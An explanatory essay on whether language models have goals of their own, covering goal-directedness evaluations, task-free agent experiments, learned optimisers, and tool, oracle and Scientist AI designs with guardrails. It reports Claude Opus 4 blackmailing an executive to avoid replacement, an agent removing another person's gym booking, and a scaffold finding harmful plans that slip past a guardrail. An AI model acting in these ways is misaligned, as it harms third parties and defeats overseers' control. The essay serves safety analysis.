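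The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. They also didn't fully use their abilities, so a model that can do something won't necessarily try to do it. However, these models date from 2025 or earlier, and results from stacking blocks may not generalize well to other work. The test also covers only the goal in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, and a model that stops measuring early could be acting on that training.

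A successor, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), also examines the model's internal activity. In its behavioural tests, an agent coped with changes that left a task equally difficult, and with goals that were only steps towards another goal, but irrelevant things that looked like goals could distract it. The study also used probes, simple programs that try to read a particular fact from that internal activity, to check for information about the goal before and after the model reasoned. Probes can help to identify a target the model represents, but to show that the target guides the model's choices, researchers also have to change the represented target and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

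### Agents with nothing to do

Another way to look for a model's own goals is to run it without a task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six commercial models as agents, three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the start of each cycle, Szeider told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent could store notes and message a human operator, and its final response in each cycle became a note to itself for the next.

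None of the 18 agents sat idle like Laplane's patients. They fell into three groups:

- Seven set themselves projects, including all the runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3. One studied how ants find food, invented an algorithm based on it, wrote the code and then looked for bugs.
- Four ran experiments on themselves. One predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, and got it wrong.
- Seven wrote philosophy about their own nature, including all three runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

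*Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* (Ou, 2026) describes a similar but informal test. Ou gave coding agents a clean computer and told them to decide for themselves what to do, for 42 rounds. Each time he restarted (he doesn't say how many times), OpenAI's Codex built a to-do list app and Claude built versions of the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die. Both projects eventually became too messy to maintain.

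These agents had no task, but they did have instructions. Szeider described the agent in the prompt as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it must "proactively choose what to explore". Ten cycles of silence would be a poor prediction of what follows such a prompt. The operator also influenced the agents through replies, telling one that the purpose was to see what it would investigate. The runs were consistent partly because Szeider ran most of the models with little or no randomness in their choice of words, although Grok 4 still appeared in all three groups.

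Szeider thinks the behaviour most likely reflects the models' training, and Ou sees the agents' choices as samples from what training made probable. On this view, an agent without a task does what training made most likely for an agent in that position. That is enough to keep it busy, and even to produce temporary goals, without any lasting preference. Researchers could test for such a preference by putting obstacles in the agent's way and seeing whether it returns to its project, or by offering it something else to do.

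The workshop paper *Wu-Wei in the Machine* (2025) proposes societies of language-model agents that receive no outside rewards. It offers a framework but doesn't test experimentally whether such a society would stay active or learn anything. Curiosity would still motivate the agents, and because curiosity ranks some outcomes above others, they would be "goal-free" only in the sense that no goals come from outside.

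### Goals that nobody asked for

Imitation is one way a model might acquire lasting goals that neither its developers nor its users gave it. People want to stay alive, to be liked and to get their own way, and a network that predicts their writing has to learn how these wants affect what they do. People have also written many stories about machines that resist being switched off. If a model is put in a similar situation, resistance may be the likely continuation.

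Some experiments fit this. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace them. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. But the scenario was artificial and read rather like a thriller. The model had also been through much more than next-word training, so imitation may not be the cause.

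Szeider's results count against a general drive of this kind. His agents produced no requests for more abilities, no complaints about their limits and no attempts to continue past the end of the session. They did write about feelings, and the agent that made the wrong prediction wrote that it had felt "a strong internal pull" to read its notes first. But a model trained on human writing would be expected to produce text about wanting, so such text is little evidence of what selected the action. To isolate imitation, researchers would need to compare models that had no reward training and differed only in whether their training text included such stories.

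The other way is for training to produce an optimiser inside the network. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They defined an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is itself a search of this kind, for networks that perform well. They argued that it might find a network that also searches, because a compact search procedure can handle more situations than a long list of stored responses.

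The inner search's objective can differ from the training objective. Suppose someone trains a network to drive to the station, and in every training town the station is next to the church. A network that looks for the church would score perfectly in training. In a town where the two are far apart, it would drive skilfully to the church instead of the station. Evolution is a real example, since it selected people for having children, yet people use contraception.

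In 2019 this was mainly a theoretical argument, but researchers have since found signs of looking ahead in trained networks. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined a model writing rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model represented words that could end the line, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line with a different ending. The intended ending was therefore a represented target that affected the words leading up to it. Next-word training may well be enough to produce such a target, because poets choose their words that way.

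But a rhyme is a goal for only one line, and the poem's form requires it. Nobody has shown that a language model contains a single objective that it carries from task to task and searches for ways to satisfy. Next-word training gives little reason to expect one, because the text is fixed and preferring some outcomes to others would not help a network predict it. Training on outcomes gives more reason, because it rewards a network for steering towards results. The comparisons with base models suggest that this training has so far mostly adjusted existing behaviour, at least in small models. Few tokens change, but Zhang and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because every later token builds on the ones before it.

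## Designs that keep the goal outside the predictor

Language models may pick up goals from imitation or from training on results, so some researchers would prefer to build a predictor that never acquires one. They would instead keep the goal in a person's instructions or in ordinary program code that people can inspect.

### Oracles, tools and services

An oracle is a very capable AI that only answers questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists Bostrom's main points. An oracle is easy to confine, and people can sometimes check its answers easily, such as the key to a code. But an oracle that acts to get as many answers right as possible has a goal mechanism. It might steer its users towards easy questions or change the world to make it more predictable, as a weather watcher could do by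 making it rain.

In a comment on Rohin Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, a reader suggests an oracle that would search its world model for a fixed number of steps and output its best answer, without modelling what the answer would cause. It couldn't deceive people on purpose, because that requires predicting how they will react. The commenter considers how to build such an oracle an open question. It would also do badly whenever its answer affects the outcome. If it forecast that a shop would run out of bread, it would not account for the rush that the forecast caused.

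Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a different arrangement in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012). He criticised an organisation that studied the dangers of AI, partly for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. As *Tools versus agents* quotes him, both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains the calculation to a person, including the action's probable results and which alternatives come close.

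Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to take or ignore. He concluded that a program like this doesn't want anything and has no reason to trick its user. But like any route planner, it has a goal mechanism, even though it can't drive the car.

That still leaves a person in control, which may be enough when the bad plans are obvious. In *Tools versus agents*, for example, an AI asked to prevent human suffering proposes either killing everyone or curing all diseases and making everyone young and immortal. Stuart Armstrong, whom Gwern cites, worries about less obvious cases, in which the tool's summary omits a drawback that matters to people or presents the plan as favorably as possible. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the most economical plan may recommend using the tool itself as an agent, since a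 capable AI is among its owner's most useful resources.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) divides the work among many AI services. In Shah's summary, each service does a bounded task and then stops. One might spend an hour making a plan, and another an hour carrying out the next step and writing instructions for the step after. A service can pursue a goal during its hour, but none optimises anything over years. The long-term aim is in the plan they hand on, which people can read.

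Drexler doesn't claim that this makes agents harmless. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he takes for granted that concerns about agents are important. It also objects that anyone who could build a safe general system out of tools could probably use the same methods to build a dangerous agent.

Karnofsky's tool and Drexler's services restrict what a goal mechanism can do, and for how long. Neither design removes it.

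### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a component that has no goal mechanism. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the design Scientist AI in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Suppose a chemistry laboratory uses it to find out why a reaction that normally yields 80 percent of the possible product now yields only 20.

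The first stage labels direct measurements (such as thermometer readings), the outputs of computations and proven statements as facts. It labels nearly everything else as a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. The supplier's certificate, for example, is a record that the supplier said the solvent was dry, which leaves open whether it was. If the labelling program wrongly entered "the solvent is dry" as a fact, the system would rule out wet solvent as an explanation, even though it might be the right one.

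The labels also affect which goals a predictor might pick up. An ordinary language model trained on "please don't switch me off" learns to produce similar text. Under Bengio and colleagues' scheme, the predictor instead learns that someone wrote those words, and has to explain why. They hope this will let it learn about people's goals without imitating them.

The second stage is the predictor, Q. It takes a statement y and some context x, and outputs a probability:

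Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, data)

The right-hand side is the posterior, the probability of y given the context and all the data. Calculating it exactly would mean assigning a probability to every possible account of how the world works, with simpler accounts more probable, and then revising these probabilities according to how well each account explains the data. Nobody could do this for a realistic body of knowledge, so training can only bring Q closer to the posterior. Q keeps no memory between questions, so it has no record of its earlier answers to use in coordinating a long plan.

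A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes hidden causes that might help with a question. Q judges how probable each cause is, and what would follow from it. The system then averages:

Q(y | x) ≈ average of Q(y | x, z), over proposed explanations z

Suppose exactly one of three things is wrong in the laboratory. Q assigns a probability of 50 percent to wet solvent, 30 percent to a worn-out catalyst and 20 percent to a faulty thermometer. Fresh solvent would have a 90 percent chance of restoring the yield in the first case and a 5 percent chance in each of the other two. The answer to "will fresh solvent restore the yield?" is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 47.5 percent. The chemists can read the proposed causes as well as the final probability.

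Whenever a source makes a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its hidden causes. For the supplier's certificate, it must propose "the solvent is dry", and Q must estimate how probable that is. This trains Q to estimate the probability of facts that nobody has measured, instead of only predicting what people say about them.

The last stage is a scaffold with a guardrail. The guardrail uses Q to estimate the chance of some harm H, such as a fire, and compares releasing an answer with withholding it:

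added risk = logit Q(H | release the answer) − logit Q(H | withhold it)

Here logit p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). If the added risk reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer. An answer that raises the chance of a fire from 0.1 to 0.2 percent has an added risk of 0.69, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 would block it. An answer that raises the chance from 10 to 12 percent has an added risk of only 0.20 and would get through, although it would cause 20 times as many extra fires. The scale mostly measures proportional increases, so whoever chooses the threshold needs to consider how likely the harm already is.

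Bengio and colleagues accept that the guardrail is a goal mechanism. They place it in the scaffold, where auditors can read the definition of harm and the threshold.

### Training that ignores consequences

An honest forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose that when the published forecast puts the chance of a bread shortage at 90 percent, people rush to buy, and the shop runs out on 90 percent of those days. When the forecast is 10 percent, the shop runs out on 10 percent of days. Both forecasts are accurate, and both average 0.09 under the weather watcher's scoring rule, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

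Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the scaffold, which must use explicit criteria that people can audit, such as picking the forecast that leads to less harm. The predictor only works out what would happen if each forecast were published, treating publication as an intervention, like switching on the hall light at noon.

Training might favour predictors that influence the world, without anyone intending or noticing it. Suppose developers released several versions of a predictor and kept the one that made the fewest errors over the following year. They would favour any version whose forecasts made the world easier to predict. In consequence-invariant training, developers never reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers cause or would cause.

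Each training run uses a dataset completed before the run begins, and developers choose between versions of the predictor by their performance on that data. If people later observe the effects of the predictor's answers, they can add those observations to the dataset for another run as ordinary records. One predictor's answers can therefore influence the data that trains the next, but no run rewards a predictor for that influence.

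Bengio and colleagues make the idea more precise with a random walk. A marker moves one step left or right along a number line. If the predictor forecasts a chance between 25 and 75 percent that the marker will move right, that forecast becomes the actual chance. A predictor could therefore drive the marker to +5 using only accurate forecasts, by forecasting 75 percent whenever the marker was below +5 and 25 percent whenever it was above.

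To rule this out, they consider what happens when left and right change places throughout the future. Nothing in the past favours either side, so a predictor with no stake in the result should give mirrored answers in mirrored situations:

Q(right | marker at z) = 1 − Q(right | marker at −z)

A predictor that forecasts 75 percent at +3 must then forecast 25 percent at −3, so it can't drive the marker to +5 from both positions. It could still drive the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. The general definition uses all rearrangements of the future that leave the past unchanged and are equally probable beforehand. The definition offers little protection where few such rearrangements exist.

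The exact posterior provably meets this condition. An imperfect predictor usually won't, because its errors will be lopsided by chance, so the requirement is only that training treat a predictor and its mirrored version alike.

A predictor might still turn out dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a bound:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones that are about equally accurate.
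- C is the most that training can multiply this share.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. In practice, no one can compute either number directly, so the bound is only as good as the reasons for thinking both are small.

They expect R to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one predictor in a hundred made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

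They say this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. The example counts answers as if each one needed its own machinery, which is the weakness Chapman found in Ginsberg's argument against universal plans. A single flaw in a network, or one hidden search for outcomes, could produce all 10,000 mistakes.

Bengio and colleagues reply that such a search would have to appear in the Explainer's readable causes or push the predictions away from the posterior, which training penalises. They also expect training not to select for this kind of flaw, since nothing in the objective rewards the harm. But they acknowledge a network might encode beliefs it can't express as statements. To test the claim about R, they suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar accuracy. This test could refute the claim by turning up many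 dangerous predictors, but couldn't prove it.

People's goals still influence what the predictor learns, because training minimizes the predictor's average error on a mix of questions that the designers choose. Bengio and colleagues require this mix to include enough questions about harm. The designers' concerns therefore determine where the predictor is most accurate, although the predictor doesn't rank safe outcomes above harmful ones.

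Scientist AI is not yet a working system. The paper gives no finished algorithm for some of its requirements, such as labelling the data. Its argument for accuracy covers the case where data and computation grow without limit. It also assumes that Q will interpret questions about unmeasured facts as people intend them, and this assumption still needs testing. The design doesn't start from an existing language model, so developers couldn't simply convert one, though Bengio and colleagues think experiments with a converted model could provide evidence.

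### Finding out why a reaction fails

The predictor can answer a great many questions about the failed reaction, but an investigation also involves choices:

1. Somebody decides that the low yield deserves attention and the noisy pump in the corner doesn't. Q would answer questions about either, so a person has to supply this goal.
2. "Why did it fail?" is not true or false, and Q only judges statements. A chemist or the scaffold has to turn it into statements such as "the solvent contains too much water", which requires knowing what sort of answer would be useful.
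3. The Explainer proposes causes and Q gives their probabilities. The scaffold decides how many causes to consider before moving on, by a preset limit or by what further thought is worth.
4. A person or the scaffold chooses which test to run first. Q can predict the results of each test, but it doesn't prefer any of them.
5. The guardrail checks whether the test is safe. People have already decided what counts as harm and how much added risk they will accept.
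6. The result becomes part of the context x, and Q revises its probabilities. If the thermometer proves sound, wet solvent rises from 50 to 62.5 percent and the catalyst from 30 to 37.5. This step needs no goal.
7. Somebody decides when to stop. A chemist who wants to publish the cause needs to identify it, while one who only wants the product could replace the solvent, the catalyst and the thermometer without ever finding out which was to blame.

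The fourth step shows how little the probabilities settle by themselves. Checking the thermometer takes ten minutes, testing the solvent for water takes an hour, and testing the catalyst takes three days. Since exactly one thing is wrong, the first two tests are enough to identify it:

| First test | Average number of tests | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent | 1.5 | 65 minutes |
| Thermometer | 1.8 | 58 minutes |

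A laboratory that wants to run the fewest tests should test the solvent first, and one that wants a quick answer should check the thermometer first. The solvent test has the higher expected information gain, at one bit compared with 0.72 for the thermometer check, but this measure doesn't include how long each test takes. Both laboratories can use the same predictor, with the same probabilities, and still be right to choose different first tests because their goals differ.

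Bengio and colleagues discuss choices like these in an appendix, responding to the objection that a competitive AI must be active because it has to run experiments, look for information, ask well-chosen questions and adapt as it goes. They propose separating the part that acts from the part that has to stay honest. The scaffold or a person can act, under criteria that others can audit, while training continues to ignore the consequences of Q's answers.

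The design allows tool use, such as searching a database or running a simulation, on three conditions. Tools must be used only to reduce the error of the predictor, Q, on the current question. Their results must be labelled in the same way as any other data and then given to Q only as context. Finally, the process must not train Q to steer the world through the tools it calls.

In the first condition, "error" means the gap between Q's answer and what the evidence supports. Read strictly, the condition covers a calculation whose result Q would otherwise have to guess. It doesn't cover the water test, which produces new evidence, so the chemist or the scaffold decides whether to run it.

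Developers might also train a component to choose which tools to use. Bengio and colleagues say that its success should be measured only by improvement in Q's predictions, not by any effect on the world. The component would then have a purely epistemic goal, so even this design could have a goal mechanism in the part that decides what to look up. They leave the design of tool-using and fully capable agents for other work, and note that training Q on feedback from its own interactions would bring back the pressure that the design tries to remove.

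The goal-free claim therefore applies to the predictor. A system that investigates the reaction also includes whatever chooses the problem and the tests and decides when to stop. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the overall system may be an agent even if Q is not.

### Will active systems outperform passive ones?

Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents both in business and in intelligence. In business, waiting for a person's approval slows the program down. If approval takes up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program only doubles the overall speed. The person may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, human players once added a good deal by choosing between the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games.

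Gwern's argument about intelligence is that a system can learn more from the same resources if it chooses which data to study, how long to compute, which experiments to run and even how to design its own network. Gwern's examples include a robot arm learning to grip. A large set of random movements would probably contain no successful grips, but a robot that tries its best movement, learns from the result and tries again can make progress. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo first learned by predicting human moves, but it needed to play against itself to become better than any human.

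Choosing each test based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a reaction fails above some temperature between 0 and 100 degrees. Finding that temperature to within a tenth of a degree takes about 1,000 tests if the chemist plans them all in advance at equal intervals, but only ten if each test is in the middle of the remaining range.

But halving the range is a fixed rule that uses the last result to choose the next test, without comparing what different tests would achieve. Some of Gwern's other examples are similar, such as attention, which lets a network give some parts of its input more weight than others. These examples show that a system benefits from adapting what it computes and observes, but not that it benefits from a goal mechanism. The case for a goal mechanism is stronger for problems like the choice between the solvent and the thermometer,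 where no simple rule suits every laboratory.

Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. The proof also compares whole systems. A predictor with a scaffold can run experiments too, so the proof doesn't show that the goal has to be inside the predictor.

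Keeping the goal outside the predictor may slow down learning. AlphaGo improved because training kept adjusting it based on the results of its own moves. Scientist AI's rules forbid training the predictor this way. A scaffold could apparently play the games and store them as records for a later training run, but the predictor would then learn in batches. Experiments would be needed to measure how much worse that would be, and Bengio and colleagues' paper contains none.

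Shah argues more modestly, on economic grounds, that a superintelligent system would probably pursue goals by default, even though it needn't. People build machines to get what they want, so the person and the machine together must pursue a goal. When the person makes the decisions, the machine doesn't need a goal of its own. But if the machine makes better decisions than the person, it is more efficient to let it make most of them, and it then has to pursue the goal itself.

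*AI safety without goal-directed behavior* proposes looking for alternatives to goal-directed AI that are nearly as efficient. Besides services like Drexler's, Shah suggests a system that follows instructions with common sense, so it wouldn't stop its user from changing an instruction just to finish carrying out the original. He also suggests corrigible AI, which roughly means AI that helps people correct it or switch it off. These designs avoid a single long-term objective that the system pursues whatever people later say, but they aren't goal-free, because all of them could compare outcomes while they work.

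In the comments, Wei Dai replies that goal-directed agents provide economic efficiency "for free", while the alternatives have to be made both efficient and safe. Competition may turn these alternatives into something close to goal-directed agents. Shah answers that a system that might cause a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, and he hopes to persuade the people who would build it. That will work only if they believe in the danger and don't expect a competitor to go ahead regardless.

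In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect any tasks that still require people to become economic bottlenecks, which will increase the pressure to automate them. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. Suppose a piece of research costs $900 in computing and $100 for a chemist to choose the tests. At a fourfold annual fall, the computing costs about $14 three years later. If the chemist's fee is unchanged, it has risen from 10 percent of the total cost to 88 percent, so the laboratory has a much stronger reason to let the scaffold choose the tests.

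Companies are already building agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to business incentives and user demand. It also claims that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, so developers can't get a docile tool just by wishing for one. Bengio and colleagues partly agree. They attribute this drive to training that rewards results, but conclude that developers should train the predictor differently.

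Companies could still use agents under the design that Lu and Bengio (2026) describe in *AI Safety*. A scaffold receives a goal from people, makes a plan and proposes actions, and the predictor checks each important action before it happens. If the scaffold proposes installing a software patch, for example, the predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Other software then compares these estimates with limits that people have set. The predictor could also check the proposals of an ordinary AI agent that nobody fully trusts. A person wouldn't have to approve every step, so the design would preserve much of the speed that Gwern and Shah think the market will demand.

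It also depends heavily on how harm is defined. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the first person on the list. Few people would have thought to list that as a harm in advance. A guardrail might have caught it with a broader question, such as whether the action would deprive someone else of something without their consent, but somebody would have had to decide to include that question. Bengio and colleagues call choosing the right definition a very difficult question and don't try to settle it.

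A more capable scaffold also requires a more reliable predictor. Suppose the guardrail rejects 999 of every 1,000 harmful plans. A scaffold that proposes one harmful plan will probably be stopped, but one that searches through 10,000 of them will find about ten that pass. This can happen without any intent to harm, as long as the scaffold keeps searching for a plan that achieves its goal and passes the guardrail. The predictor therefore has to be most reliable on the unusual plans that a strong search finds, which may be unlike anything in its data. Bengio and colleagues exclude both adversarial questions and the safety of agentic scaffolds from their paper's scope.
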